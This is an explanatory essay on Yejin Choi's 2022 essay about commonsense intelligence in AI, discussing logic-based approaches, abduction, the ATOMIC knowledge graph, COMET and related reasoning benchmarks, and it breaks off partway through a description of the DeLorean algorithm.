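# Yejin Choi's "The Curious Case of Commonsense Intelligence" (Daedalus, 2022)

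## What the essay argues about common sense, language and logic

*The Curious Case of Commonsense Intelligence* is an essay by the computer scientist Yejin Choi on why common sense is so easy for people but so hard for machines. It appeared in spring 2022 in *AI & Society*, a special issue of Dædalus, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Choi was then a professor at the University of Washington and a senior research manager at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, where she led Mosaic, a project on common sense. The issue contained twenty-five essays and was the journal's first on artificial intelligence since 1988. Choi's essay was in a section on language and reasoning, alongside essays by Christopher Manning and Mira Murati. The guest editor, James Manyika, wrote in his introduction, *Getting AI Right* (2022), that Manning and Choi both stress how hard reasoning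 and commonsense understanding remain, despite the surprising performance of large language models.

Choi uses "common sense" to mean the ability to reason intuitively about everyday situations, using background knowledge of the physical and social world. A language model is a neural network trained on text to predict the next word, which lets it generate text. An off-the-shelf model is one that researchers use after general training, without training it further for the task. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised set of examples. Scale means the size of a model and the amount of data and computation used to train it. A knowledge graph stores each fact as two items linked by a named relation, for example "umbrella", "used for", "keeping dry".

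Common sense had a poor reputation as a research subject when Choi took it up. In her 2021 talk *Commonsense AI*, she listed the advice that circulated around 2017: the work would fail, it belonged to the 1970s and 80s, and one should not even say the word. She illustrated the kind of reasoning she wanted to study with the headline "Cheeseburger stabbing". Grammar allows several readings, including one in which a cheeseburger stabs a person. Readers settle on a fight between people over a cheeseburger because they know that nobody can stab with a burger (physical knowledge) and that stabbing a person is a serious wrong and therefore newsworthy (social knowledge).

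### Two monsters in a tunnel

The essay's main example is *Terror Subterra*, an optical illusion by the psychologist Roger Shepard that shows two monsters in a tunnel, one behind the other. Computer vision systems of 2022 could identify that much. A person looking at the drawing also infers that the monsters are running, that the one behind is chasing the one in front, and that the chaser means harm and the other is afraid. The viewer supplies the motion, the menace and the fear, because the picture is still and Shepard gave both monsters exactly the same face.

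Choi draws four properties of intuitive inference from the monster example. People make the inference at once, without first considering and rejecting the idea that the monsters are running backwards, standing on one foot or swimming in the ocean, and it takes some effort to think of such alternatives. The possible inferences are unlimited, because people can always build new concepts out of others; Choi cites Douglas Hofstadter and Emmanuel Sander, who hold that concepts vastly outnumber words. Intuitive inferences are also defeasible, meaning that a reasoner may withdraw a reasonable conclusion on learning more. A viewer who hears that the monsters have kind hearts, or are practising a dance move, no longer infers hostility and fear. Finally, the inferences rest on background knowledge of how bodies move and what a pursuer usually wants.

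Choi's evidence for the first property is introspective. Readers can test it on themselves with the drawing, but they can only observe what reaches consciousness. Choi goes further and writes that people draw these inferences without ever listing and weighing the less likely ones. Introspection cannot rule out that the brain weighs alternatives unconsciously.

### Generating an answer word by word

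Most machine learning benchmarks of the time, especially those for reasoning, were categorisation tasks. The designers fixed a set of labels in advance, and the model scored each one and returned the highest-scoring. This works for a narrow task such as naming the object in a photograph, but not for the tunnel picture, where the designers would need a label for everything a viewer might infer.

The arithmetic shows why longer lists of labels do not help. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10,000^10, or 10^40, strings of ten words, and no machine can score them one by one. A language model splits the problem up. It treats the probability of an answer y1, y2, …, yn to an input x as a product:

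P(y | x) = P(y1 | x) × P(y2 | x, y1) × … × P(yn | x, y1, …, yn−1)

At each step the system scores the possible next words and picks one, so a ten-word answer needs ten rounds of 10,000 scores, or 100,000 in all. Each round is still a choice from a fixed list, the vocabulary, so generation differs less from choosing a label than it first appears to, but the system never has to list whole sentences. Choi compares generating word by word to thinking out loud, when a speaker begins a sentence without having planned its end. She points to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which wrote coherent paragraphs this way.

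Choi argues that language is the best medium for stating an inference, because any labelling scheme or logical notation will leave out some of what ordinary sentences can express. She also holds that people acquire their knowledge of the world through language, despite its ambiguities and the contradictions in books, news and even science. This second claim is too broad. Brachman and Levesque (2021), in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, cite work by the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, who finds that the human mind has "more content than we thought" in its starting state. Small children also learn a good deal about falling cups before they can talk. Language could still be the best medium for expressing common sense even if much of common sense has other sources.

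### The case against formal logic

Choi argues mainly against formal logic. She treats language models as the technical foundation for what she wants to build, though she thinks off-the-shelf models fall far short of robust common sense. Her only claim about scale is that it is not enough. In the 2021 talk, she compared relying on it to trying to reach the moon by making the world's tallest building taller. One of her slides shows GPT-3 continuing the cheeseburger headline with a story in which the cheeseburger goes to the morgue. She proposes teaching such models, and uses ATOMIC, a knowledge graph of everyday facts, to train a model called COMET.

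Logic is the older approach in the field. Researchers write knowledge as symbols and rules, and a program derives what follows from them. In *Circumscription*, John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, recalls that around 1960 he proposed a program with common sense. It would hold most of its knowledge as sentences in a logical language and deduce what to do next. According to Manyika, the symbolic approach dominated AI for decades.

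Choi objects that logic and intuitive reasoning have different purposes. Logic is meant to be correct, so its conclusions must be true if its premises are. Intuitive reasoning is for guessing what is plausible from a partial view, as when people read between the lines of a text or infer what lies outside the frame of a picture. A system that accepts only guaranteed conclusions would infer almost nothing from the tunnel picture. Choi cites the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, in whose account of human reason logic "plays at best a marginal role".

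Choi's bigger objection concerns "scale", by which she means how much of life the reasoning must cover. Formal systems almost always assume that an oracle will supply the variables and rules. "There is no such oracle," Choi writes. Nobody knew how to produce enough variables and rules automatically, and the sets that scientists wrote by hand proved too narrow and brittle. New everyday situations also keep requiring concepts and rules that nobody has written yet.

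Choi argues that adding probabilities to logic doesn't remove the bottleneck, because the program still reasons over a small, fixed set of variables. Suppose a program holds that a monster running behind another is chasing it with probability 0.9, and that the probability falls to 0.05 if the two are rehearsing a dance. The program can now draw uncertain conclusions and revise them, which seems to answer the objection about purpose. But somebody first had to think of dancing, make it a variable and connect it to chasing.

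### Deduction, induction and abduction

Choi then asks what kind of reasoning the tunnel calls for. Deduction applies a general rule to a case, and induction moves from cases to a general rule. She thinks that neither accounts for the chase. That takes abductive reasoning, which means inferring the most plausible explanation of a partial observation. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce introduced the idea, which Choi dates to 1865. She adds that Conan Doyle was wrong to call Sherlock Holmes's method deduction, since Holmes nearly always works by abduction. Her monsters illustrate all three:

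| Type of reasoning | What one starts from | What one concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Two monsters are running down the tunnel, and the front one is Jack. | Jack is running down the tunnel. |
| Induction | A monster in the tunnel is running. Another comes in and starts to run. | All the monsters in the tunnel are running. |
| Abduction | Two monsters are running down the tunnel in sequence. | The one behind is chasing the other and has hostile intentions. |

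According to Choi, only abduction yields new information, while deduction and induction restate what the premises already contain. She is right about deduction, but her claim about induction goes against the standard view in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) sets out that view, on which induction and abduction are both "ampliative", meaning that the conclusion goes beyond what the premises logically contain. They differ in that abduction appeals to explanation, while induction appeals only to observed frequencies. For example, if 96 per cent of Flemish college students speak both Dutch and French and Louise is a Flemish college student, one may infer by induction that she speaks both, but the premises do not guarantee it because she could be among the other 4 per cent.

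Choi's example of induction only sums up observed cases. If the tunnel holds just the two monsters observed, "all the monsters in the tunnel are running" restates the two observations, and the inference is really a deduction. A proper induction would predict that the next monster to enter will run too, which could turn out to be false.

Choi's remark probably goes back to Peirce, who called abduction "the only logical operation which introduces any new idea". Her contrast holds up if it is read as a claim about new ideas rather than new information. The prediction about the next monster gives us new information, but it uses only concepts already in the premises. "Chasing" and "hostile" are new concepts, because neither appears in the description of two monsters running in sequence.

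Peirce's version of abduction has its own difficulty, which bears on Choi's project. His schema runs as follows: a surprising fact C is observed; if A were true, C would be a matter of course; so there is reason to suspect A. Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* recounts, that A already appears in the second premise, so somebody must have thought of it before the inference began. The schema covers what to do with a hypothesis but not where hypotheses come from. A language model that generates candidate explanations could fill that gap. But philosophers today mostly use "abduction" for inference to the best explanation, which involves comparing candidates, and Choi's intuitive reasoner compares none consciously. Bas van Fraassen warned that the best of the explanations one happens to have considered may be "the best of a bad lot",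 and the danger is greater when there is only one candidate.

### Logics that take conclusions back

Deductive logic is monotonic, meaning that if a set of premises supports a conclusion, it still does after more premises are added. In nonmonotonic reasoning, adding a premise can remove a conclusion. Logicians began building formal systems for this kind of reasoning in the late 1970s, and by 1980 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* had devoted a special issue to them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001). These systems are the obvious test of Choi's objection about purpose, because their designers set out to model plausible conclusions that later facts can overturn.

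One of the best known is default logic. Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, describes default conclusions as beliefs that later observations may modify or reject. A default rule has three parts, a prerequisite, a justification and a conclusion, in the form

(prerequisite : justification) / conclusion

If the prerequisite is known and nothing shows the justification to be false, one may draw the conclusion. The inferences about the tunnel fit the format easily:

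(x runs behind y : x chases y) / x chases y

(x chases y : x is hostile) / x is hostile

The system starts with the single fact that monster *a* runs behind monster *b*. Nothing contradicts a chase, so it concludes that *a* chases *b*. That conclusion satisfies the prerequisite of the other rule, and the system adds that *a* is hostile. It revises these conclusions when given new facts, much as a viewer would. If the system is told that the two are practising a dance, and has a strict rule that monsters practising a dance are not chasing each other, the justification "*a* chases *b*" becomes false. The system then withdraws the chase, and also the hostility, which had the chase as its prerequisite. If it is told instead that *a* has a kind heart, and has a strict rule that the kind-hearted are not hostile, it withdraws only the hostility.

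McCarthy's circumscription reaches a similar result by another route. The rule would now read: a monster that runs behind another, and is not abnormal in this respect, is chasing it. Circumscription then keeps the set of abnormal things as small as the facts allow. In symbols, where A(P) collects what is known about the abnormality predicate P,

A(P) ∧ ¬∃Q [A(Q) ∧ Q < P]

so P fits the facts and no smaller predicate Q does. With no report of anything odd, no monster counts as abnormal and the chase follows. If dancers count as abnormal, news of a rehearsal blocks it.

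So the objection about purpose holds against classical deduction but not against this family of logics. Choi knew of these logics, since she uses the term "nonmonotonic" and her endnote cites the 2019 revision of the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. That entry treats guessing from wet streets that it has rained as a case for such logics. Her text does not discuss default logic or circumscription. She says there was little earlier work on abductive and counterfactual reasoning, and that most of it was not connected to natural language.

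The essay does suggest she would answer that nobody can supply enough rules. In the example above, the dance ruled out the chase only because someone had written a rule connecting dances with chases. Without that rule, a system told that the monsters are dancing will still conclude that one is chasing the other. It would also need rules for a game of tag, a race, a film set, or a third monster out of view from which both are fleeing. The last case can also create a conflict between defaults. If another default says that creatures running the same way are escaping a common danger, and a strict rule prevents both explanations from being true together, default logic yields two rival sets of conclusions, one with a chase and one with a shared flight. A sceptical reasoner, who accepts only what appears in both sets, concludes neither. Logicians can rank the defaults to break the tie, but somebody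 has to supply the ranking as well.

These logics also don't match the speed of intuition. Default logic in its general form requires consistency checks that no algorithm can always complete, and circumscription uses second-order logic, which has no complete proof procedure. More restricted systems, such as logic programs, avoid the worst of these problems. Poole's *On the Comparison of Theories* (1985) treats defaults as possible hypotheses that explain results, which is close to abduction, but the defaults have to be there beforehand. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* described the formal study of abduction and of scientific induction as "quite rudimentary". Choi's case against logic therefore depends on the supply of concepts and rules, which makes it a practical argument about what people had managed to write down by 2022. She doesn't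 prove that the supply must always fall short.

### A rival programme

Ronald Brachman and Hector Levesque, computer scientists who have long worked on knowledge representation, agree with Choi that decades of effort had produced no system with serious general common sense. Unlike her, they attribute the failure to researchers of every school, logical or neural, putting nearly all their energy into commonsense knowledge and far too little into its use. Choi's definition of common sense centres on reasoning, but they centre theirs on action, defining it as the ability to make effective use of everyday, experiential knowledge "in achieving ordinary, practical goals".

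Brachman and Levesque's main example is Cyc, a project begun in the 1980s to write down what everybody knows, such as that people who die stay dead. By 2019 it had millions of pieces of knowledge and more than 1,100 specialised reasoning modules. Brachman and Levesque compare systems of this kind to a calculator for facts. The user enters premises, presses a button and gets conclusions that matter only to the user, because the machine has no goals or history of its own. They make the same criticism of COMET, a newer system they describe as "still focused on expanding knowledge bases".

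Brachman and Levesque suggest that people act by routine most of the time, as when brushing their teeth or driving to work, and use common sense when something unexpected happens. People draw on past experience to explain the surprise quickly or decide what to do next, and if that fails, they think harder. A machine would need some mechanism to detect the surprise, retrieve the relevant knowledge, and determine when to switch to slower analysis. Brachman and Levesque therefore want a science that studies learning and the overall architecture of the mind alongside knowledge and reasoning, and they ask what would count as a test for common sense.

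This is a fair challenge to the tunnel example. Someone looking at Shepard's drawing has nothing at stake in whether the chase is real. A system could describe the scene perfectly and still drive a car into a flooded street. But an agent that cannot tell a chase from a dance will act badly, however well its parts fit together. Brachman and Levesque also offer questions and a direction for research, but no working system to compare with those Choi describes. They do not explain how a machine would overcome the shortage of written rules, except to say that most of its common sense should come from experience.

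Some of their concerns reappear in Choi's closing list of open problems. She wants methods that let machines keep learning knowledge and reasoning for as long as they are in use, and through interaction. She also asks for new ways to learn abstraction and analogy, and for a deep integration of language with perception, which any system would need to infer the story from the lines of Shepard's drawing. The last problem is how to make commonsense knowledge and reasoning consistent and open to inspection. Her choice of language over logic makes this harder, because a program that generates each inference afresh can contradict its earlier inferences and has no list of rules to check for the error.

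## ATOMIC and COMET, a knowledge graph and the model trained on it

Like the logical systems that Choi criticises, ATOMIC began with people writing knowledge down by hand, but they wrote in everyday English. Choi calls the result a textbook for neural networks, and COMET was trained on it.

### How crowd workers wrote ATOMIC

Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018) built *ATOMIC* from 24,313 everyday events. They collected common phrases from stories, books, Google's counts of word sequences and Wiktionary's list of idioms. They then replaced people with placeholders, producing events such as "PersonX pays PersonY a compliment". When an event involved several people, three workers decided which mentions referred to the same person, because "PersonX breaks PersonX's arm" and "PersonX breaks PersonY's arm" have different consequences.

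Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then answered questions about each event, such as what PersonX needed to do beforehand. Up to three workers answered each question, and each gave up to four answers in their own words. A fixed list of categories would have taken them longer to learn and restricted what they could express. Sap and colleagues asked people instead of extracting facts from existing text because what people write about, and how often, differs systematically from what happens in the world (reporting bias).

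The questions correspond to nine if-then relations. Six concern PersonX and have names beginning with "x", and three concern other people and begin with "o". Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020), in *(COMET-)ATOMIC 2020*, who later extended the graph, illustrate all nine with one event, "X gives Y gifts":

| Relation | What it records | Example answer |
|---|---|---|
| xIntent | why X does it | to be thoughtful |
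| xNeed | what X must do first | buy the presents |
| xAttr | how others see X | generous |
| xReact | how X feels afterwards | good about oneself |
| xWant | what X wants to do next | hug Y |
| xEffect | what happens to X | gets hugged |
| oReact | how others feel | appreciated |
| oWant | what others want to do next | open the gift |
| oEffect | what happens to others | Y blushes |

The first version of ATOMIC has 877,108 triples, each made up of an event, a relation and an answer. When other workers checked the entries for a random sample of 100 events, they judged 86.2% valid. Validity was lowest for entries on how others see X (78%) and highest for entries on how X feels (95%).

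Little of ATOMIC's knowledge was in earlier collections. Only 0.42% of its events appear in OpenCyc, a public part of Cyc. ConceptNet, a large graph that mostly records what kind of thing something is, contains at most 7% of ATOMIC's triples for any type of relation.

### The 2020 version

Hwang and colleagues enlarged ATOMIC to 1.33 million facts and 23 relations. They kept the nine social relations and added seven about physical things and seven about how events are connected. One new relation records what objects are used for, including unusual uses such as wearing a popcorn bucket as a hat. About 172,000 of the facts came from ConceptNet. Workers accepted 91.3% of a sample from the new graph and 88.5% of one from the old graph, but the difference was not statistically significant.

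Another new relation, HinderedBy, records what could prevent an event and has 106,658 entries. Workers read the event phrased as a wish, such as "X wants to adopt a cat", and wrote down reasons it might fail, such as X being allergic to cats, there being no pet store nearby, or the landlord forbidding pets. These obstacles resemble the exceptions that default logic needs, but people without training wrote them in ordinary phrases. The entries are also defeasible. For example, "X can't read" is a plausible obstacle to "X writes stories" until one learns that X has written stories before.

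Hwang and colleagues do not expect any handmade graph to cover every situation. Choi agrees, noting that ATOMIC's 1.3 million facts include neither a man stacking kindling nor Shepard's monsters. They therefore value the graph for what a model can learn from it about events the graph leaves out.

### How COMET produces an inference

*COMET* (Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) fine-tuned GPT, the 2018 predecessor of GPT-3, on ATOMIC's triples. Each triple became one sequence containing the event ("PersonX goes to the mall"), a marker for the relation (xIntent) and the answer ("to buy clothes"). The model receives the event and the relation and predicts the answer one word at a time.

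Training maximises the log-likelihood of the answer's words, which is the same as minimising

L = − Σ log P(xₜ | event, relation, earlier words of the answer)

where the sum runs over the words xₜ of the answer only. Suppose the model gives "to" a probability of 0.5, then "buy" 0.2, then "clothes" 0.1. The whole answer has a probability of 0.01, and the loss is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. If training raises "clothes" to 0.4, the probability of the answer becomes 0.04 and the loss falls to about 3.2. After many such adjustments, a user can enter a new event and a relation, and the model will generate an answer whether or not anything similar is in the graph.

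Bosselut and colleagues tested COMET on events that were not in its training data. When it gave a single answer, choosing the most likely word at each step, workers rated 77.5% of its answers plausible, compared with 86.2% of the human-written entries. This comparison somewhat favours COMET, because it compares the model's first choice with everything that people wrote. The results also varied widely between relations. COMET scored 92% to the humans' 95% on how X feels, but only 53% to their 84% on what happens to X.

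With ten answers for each event and relation, COMET's score dropped to 56.5%. An identical network without pretraining on general text scored 49.5%, and the best earlier model, by Sap and colleagues, scored 47.9%. So most of COMET's advantage over earlier work came from pretraining. The ten-answer scores are low partly because many events affect only X. For these events, "none" is the right answer for the relations about other people, and a list of ten different answers can contain it only once.

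### Kindling and matches

COMET's best-known example came out of an argument on Twitter, recounted in Quanta Magazine's *Common Sense Comes Closer to Computers* (2020). In October 2019, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gave GPT-2 a sentence to complete about what you typically start when you stack kindling and logs in a fireplace and drop some matches. GPT-2 completed it with "ick", and on another attempt with "irc channel full of people". Choi saw his post shortly before a conference talk on COMET. She entered "Gary stacks kindling and logs and drops some matches", and COMET generated ten guesses about his reasons. The first two were "wanted to start a fire" and "to make a fire". She posted the guesses in reply and added them to her talk.

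The two systems were given different tasks. Marcus used an open-ended sentence to ask GPT-2 for the result of the action. Choi reworded the prompt to suit COMET's format and asked for the person's motive, a relation on which COMET had been unusually good in testing. COMET also had ten attempts, and not all of them made sense. Marcus had also chosen his example to show GPT-2 at its worst. The exchange shows that COMET could get this case right, but not how often it would succeed on others. The ratings above are much better evidence of its success rate.

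Choi uses the example again in the essay, with output from the newer COMET. She counts as correct the inference that Gary first needed "to get a lighter", though he is dropping matches and has no obvious need for a lighter.

Marcus replied in Quanta Magazine that COMET guesses decently but not consistently, and that statistics are not understanding. Choi conceded that COMET "relies on surface patterns" and argued that the remedy was to supply more informative ones. The magazine's reporter also tried "Daddy goed to work", and COMET inferred that Daddy wanted to make money and that others saw him as hardworking. Choi remarked that Cyc could not have handled the sentence unless somebody had coded "goed" as "went". This illustrates her case for language over logic better than the kindling example does, because the reporter chose the input and she expected it to be difficult.

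### The comparison with GPT-3

In 2020, Hwang and colleagues trained new versions of COMET on the larger ATOMIC and compared them with models not trained on it. Each model completed 5,000 prompts that paired a relation with an event or object absent from the training data. Workers then rated the completions.

| Model | Parameters | Use of ATOMIC | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET on BART | about 0.4 billion | fine-tuned on the graph | 84.5% |
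| GPT-3 | 175 billion | a few examples in the prompt | 73.0% |
| COMET on GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | fine-tuned on the graph | 72.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | none | 36.6% |

GPT-3 was more than 400 times larger than BART, a language model designed for tasks such as summarising and translating, but scored nearly 12 points lower. Hwang and colleagues concluded that good handwritten knowledge remained valuable even with very large models. But GPT-2 XL, after the same training as BART, did no better than GPT-3 did with a few examples, so the choice of starting model made as much difference as the one they emphasise between BART and GPT-3.

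GPT-3 was the largest model of 2020, and we cannot infer from its score how COMET would compare with a language model of 2026.

### Knowledge, or a way to express it

Choi writes that COMET "can generalize far beyond the limited scope" of ATOMIC. The tests support this claim in one sense, since none of the test events occurred in training. It is less clear whether fine-tuning on the graph taught the model new facts about everyday life or taught it to express, in ATOMIC's format, what it had already learned from general text.

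Hwang and colleagues raise this doubt too. They reason that because the test events were new, what COMET represents about them must come from its earlier training on language, so COMET may have learned an "interface" to that knowledge. Their results on HinderedBy show how hard it is to tell. Raters accepted 1.3% of the untuned GPT-2 XL's answers and 85% of those from COMET on BART. GPT-2 XL may have lacked the knowledge, or it may have learned plenty about allergies and landlords but failed because a clipped phrase gave it no clue what sort of answer was wanted.

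An example from the 2019 COMET study supports the interface explanation. Bosselut and colleagues also trained a version of COMET on ConceptNet, where the only training entry about mangoes was that people use them for salsa. The pretrained model still produced "mango is a fruit". The version without pretraining produced "mango is a spice", which is plausible given only the salsa entry.

In *Analyzing Commonsense Emergence in Few-shot Knowledge Models*, Da, Le Bras and colleagues (2021) tested the idea by using far fewer training examples. They fine-tuned T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters, on three examples for each of the 23 relations, or 69 in all. Raters accepted 75.7% of its answers, compared with 86.4% after training on the full graph of more than a million examples. For GPT-3, the acceptance rate rose from 39.9% with no examples to 71.7% with three in the prompt.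 The GPT-3 result is especially informative because a prompt leaves the model's parameters unchanged, and three examples cannot contain the facts about thousands of other events.

Da and colleagues also measured which parts of the network changed during fine-tuning. The largest changes were in the attention layers, which control how the model combines information from different words. The feed-forward layers, where earlier research had located much of a model's stored knowledge, changed little. They take this as further support for the interface explanation. But the measurements cover training on at most 300 examples per relation, so they don't show what changes when a model is trained on the full graph.

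Smaller models fit the account less well. GPT-2 XL reached only 40.1% after fine-tuning on three examples per relation, but 72.5% after fine-tuning on the full graph. The experiment can't show whether the model needed far more examples to learn the format, or lacked the knowledge and acquired some of it from ATOMIC.

Wang, Ilievski and colleagues found a different limit in *Do Language Models Perform Generalizable Commonsense Inference?* (2021). They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on ATOMIC, ConceptNet and a graph of elementary science, and split the test questions by whether the correct answer had appeared anywhere in training. The model handled new events adequately when the answer was a familiar phrase, but did much worse when the answer was new. Training on two of the graphs did not help it learn the third, even when the researchers gave it only 1% of the third graph's data. If ATOMIC taught general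 common sense, we would expect some benefit to carry over, although these graphs overlap very little. The researchers scored answers by their similarity to reference answers, which can penalise a good answer that is worded unexpectedly.

The original COMET results also support this. Every event in the test was new, but about 90% of COMET's answers were phrases it had already seen as answers in training. It generalised largely by matching new situations with familiar responses. That is useful, and much of human common sense may work similarly, but it is narrower than "far beyond" suggests. Choi co-authored the papers by Hwang and Da, yet her essay keeps the textbook image and does not discuss the interface.

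### A graph written by GPT-3

The essay presents Symbolic Knowledge Distillation as a successor to ATOMIC and COMET. The idea is that a large model that already holds commonsense knowledge should be able to write it out as training material. In ordinary distillation, a small "student" network learns to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher". *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (West, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2021) instead had the teacher write sentences that people could read and check, and trained the student on those.

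West and colleagues selected 100 good events from ATOMIC and showed GPT-3 ten at a time for it to continue the list, which produced 165,000 new events. A smaller version of GPT-3 then wrote ten inferences per event for each of seven relations about causes and effects, again with ten human-written examples as a guide. Removing duplicates and fragments left 6.46 million triples. They put the cost at about $6,000, compared with $40,000 for the roughly 600,000 human-written triples on the same relations.

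Raters accepted 78.5% of the machine's triples and 86.8% of the human ones. To close the gap, West and colleagues collected human judgements on 10,000 of the machine's triples and trained a "critic", a separate model that predicts whether a person would accept a triple. In symbols,

P(x) ∝ P_GPT-3(x | prompt) × A(x)

where A(x) is 1 if the critic accepts triple x and 0 if it rejects it. The critic removes items such as "X cannot find his shirt, as a result X is wearing a shirt". How much it removes depends on how strict one makes it:

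| Corpus | Triples | Accepted by raters |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.6 million | 86.8% |
| GPT-3, no filter | 6.5 million | 78.5% |
| GPT-3, mild filter | 5.1 million | 88.4% |
| GPT-3, strict filter | 2.5 million | 96.4% |

The student model, GPT-2 XL, scored 87.5% on held-out ATOMIC events when trained on the strictly filtered corpus. The same model scored 81.5% when trained on the human-written graph, and GPT-3 itself scored 73.3%. Even when trained on unfiltered output, the student beat GPT-3, with 78.4%. West and colleagues suggest that concentrating on one narrow task may have helped the student.

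Choi reports that the machine-written graph can exceed the human one in scale, quality and diversity. The claim about quality depends on the filter, and the study covers seven of ATOMIC's 23 relations. The machine-written graph is more diverse as a whole, but not for some relations. For the relation describing how X feels, GPT-3 wrote over a million triples with about 2,000 different answers, while people wrote 62,000 triples with about 12,000 different answers.

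She also writes that machines can now author a graph "with which to teach themselves". People still supplied the relations, the sample events, the examples in the prompts and the 10,000 judgements. That is much less than writing the whole graph, and far too little to contain millions of facts about daily life, so most of the knowledge must have come from the text on which OpenAI trained GPT-3. The examples showed GPT-3 what to write, and the critic learned from the judgements what to discard. For a model as large as GPT-3, the human contribution is therefore better described as an interface to knowledge the model already had than as a textbook.

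### Knowledge graphs in 2025 and 2026

Recent work continues to use language models to supply the content of the graphs. *Commonsense Generation and Evaluation for Dialogue Systems using Large Language Models* (2025) takes its list of relations, which serve as questions to ask about an event, from ATOMIC and has a language model write the inferences for each turn of a conversation. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026) is about extracting a graph of cultural common sense from language models.

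Graphs can still help with facts that a model is unlikely to know. In *ARK-V1* (Klein and Ohnemus, 2025), a language model explores a knowledge graph step by step to answer questions that combine common sense with facts about obscure people, places and things. Its conditional accuracy was substantially higher than that of models that reasoned step by step without the graph. But that graph supplies information about rarely mentioned entities, whereas ATOMIC records what almost everybody knows. It is still unclear whether a graph like ATOMIC would improve a current model. Finding out would require testing such a model on unseen events before and after training on the graph, and giving the untrained version a few examples of the format first.

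## DeLorean and the tests of abductive and defeasible reasoning

COMET makes inferences about a single event, but an explanation usually has to fit several observations. In *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning*, Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) built the first large dataset for testing whether language models can find such explanations. Choi co-authored this paper, as well as the work on defeasible inference and the DeLorean algorithm described below.

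### Choosing and writing an explanation

The dataset, ART, contains about 20,000 pairs of observations and more than 200,000 candidate explanations. Each pair is the first and last sentence of a five-sentence story. Crowd workers read the two sentences and wrote what might have happened in between. In a separate task, workers changed up to five words of a good explanation to produce a bad one. In one item, Jenny cleans her house, leaves a window slightly open and goes to work, then comes home to a mess, and the most likely explanation is that a burglar got in.

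Bhagavatula and colleagues set two tasks. In one, the model chooses between two explanations, and in the other it has to write its own. Either way, the best explanation h of the observations O1 and O2 is the one with the highest probability given both, and by Bayes' rule

P(h | O1, O2) ∝ P(O2 | h, O1) × P(h | O1)

One of their examples shows why the first factor must include O1. Carl goes to a shop desperate for flour tortillas and leaves very frustrated. Either the cashier was rude, or the shop had only corn tortillas. With some invented probabilities, the sum looks like this:

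| | Rude cashier | Only corn tortillas |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that it happens on Carl's visit | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Probability that it frustrates an average shopper | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Probability that it frustrates Carl | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Product, using the average shopper | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Product, using Carl | 0.010 | 0.018 |

A model that considers each observation separately picks the explanation about the cashier, because picking the one about the tortillas requires connecting Carl's frustration with what he came for.

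The best model of 2019, a fine-tuned version of Google's language model BERT, chose correctly 68.9% of the time, compared with 91.4% for people and 50% for guessing. Part of the gap between BERT and people arose because Bhagavatula and colleagues, when building the dataset, kept the pairs of explanations that were hard for BERT to tell apart, which lowered its score from over 88%. BERT also did little of the joint reasoning that Carl's case requires. A version given only the second observation still scored 66.6%, and a version that treated the two observations separately did as well as one that could combine them.

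Writing explanations was harder. Human judges accepted 96% of explanations written by people but only 45% of those from the best model, a fine-tuned GPT-2 that also received COMET's inferences about each observation. Without COMET, the model scored 42%, so the knowledge from ATOMIC helped only slightly.

### Strengthening and weakening a conclusion

*Thinking Like a Skeptic* (Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues, 2020) tests defeasible reasoning by adding a third sentence, called an update, to a premise and a hypothesis. The update is a "strengthener" if it would make a person find the hypothesis more likely, and a "weakener" if it would make them find it less likely. In one example, the premise is that two men and a dog are standing among rolling green hills, and the hypothesis is that the men are farmers. An update saying that the men are holding pitchforks is a strengthener, and one saying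 that they are studying a tour map is a weakener.

Crowd workers wrote about 231,000 updates for hypotheses from a set of image captions, ATOMIC and a collection of social norms. ATOMIC's entries on what could hinder an event resemble these updates, but they concern whether the event happens. An update can also change how we interpret an event that did happen. If someone throws a pool party, we may infer that they wanted to see their friends, until we learn that it was a family reunion.

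RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, nearly matched people at telling strengtheners from weakeners:

| Source of the hypothesis | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, update only | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions | 81.6% | 65.1% | 83.6% |
| ATOMIC | 78.3% | 65.2% | 78.2% |
| Social norms | 86.2% | 71.6% | 87.6% |

The middle column shows a weakness in the test. A model that sees neither premise nor hypothesis should score about 50%, so the higher scores mean that the workers' wording must often have revealed the answer. Some updates, such as "The people are toddlers", reveal nothing on their own. In that example, from *NLI under the Microscope* (2025), some people around a table seem to be having a work meeting until we learn that they are toddlers.

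Rudinger and colleagues therefore put more weight on a second task, in which the model writes the update. GPT-2 XL succeeded 62% to 68% of the time, depending on the source, while people succeeded 78% to 87% of the time. In a third to a half of cases, at least one sentence appeared among both the model's five best strengtheners and its five best weakeners for the same hypothesis. The model could write relevant updates but couldn't reliably control whether they strengthened or weakened the hypothesis.

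### How DeLorean uses the ending

Generating text word by word from left to right suits continuing a story but not filling in its missing middle, which has to fit the ending that follows. In *Back to the Future*, Qin, Shwartz and colleagues (2020) wanted to solve this problem without fine-tuning. Their algorithm, DeLorean, is named after the time-travelling car in the film.

X is the beginning, Z is the ending and Y is the missing text. In one example, Ray is making his daughter a swing (X) and later runs to check that she is okay (Z). The model, a GPT-2 with 345 million parameters, first reads X and continues it as usual, ignoring Z. DeLorean stores this draft as numbers instead of words. At each of 15 positions, every word in the vocabulary has a score, and a higher score makes the word more likely. The algorithm can adjust scores gradually, which it could not do with words.

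In the backward pass, DeLorean calculates how improbable the ending is, given the beginning and the draft:

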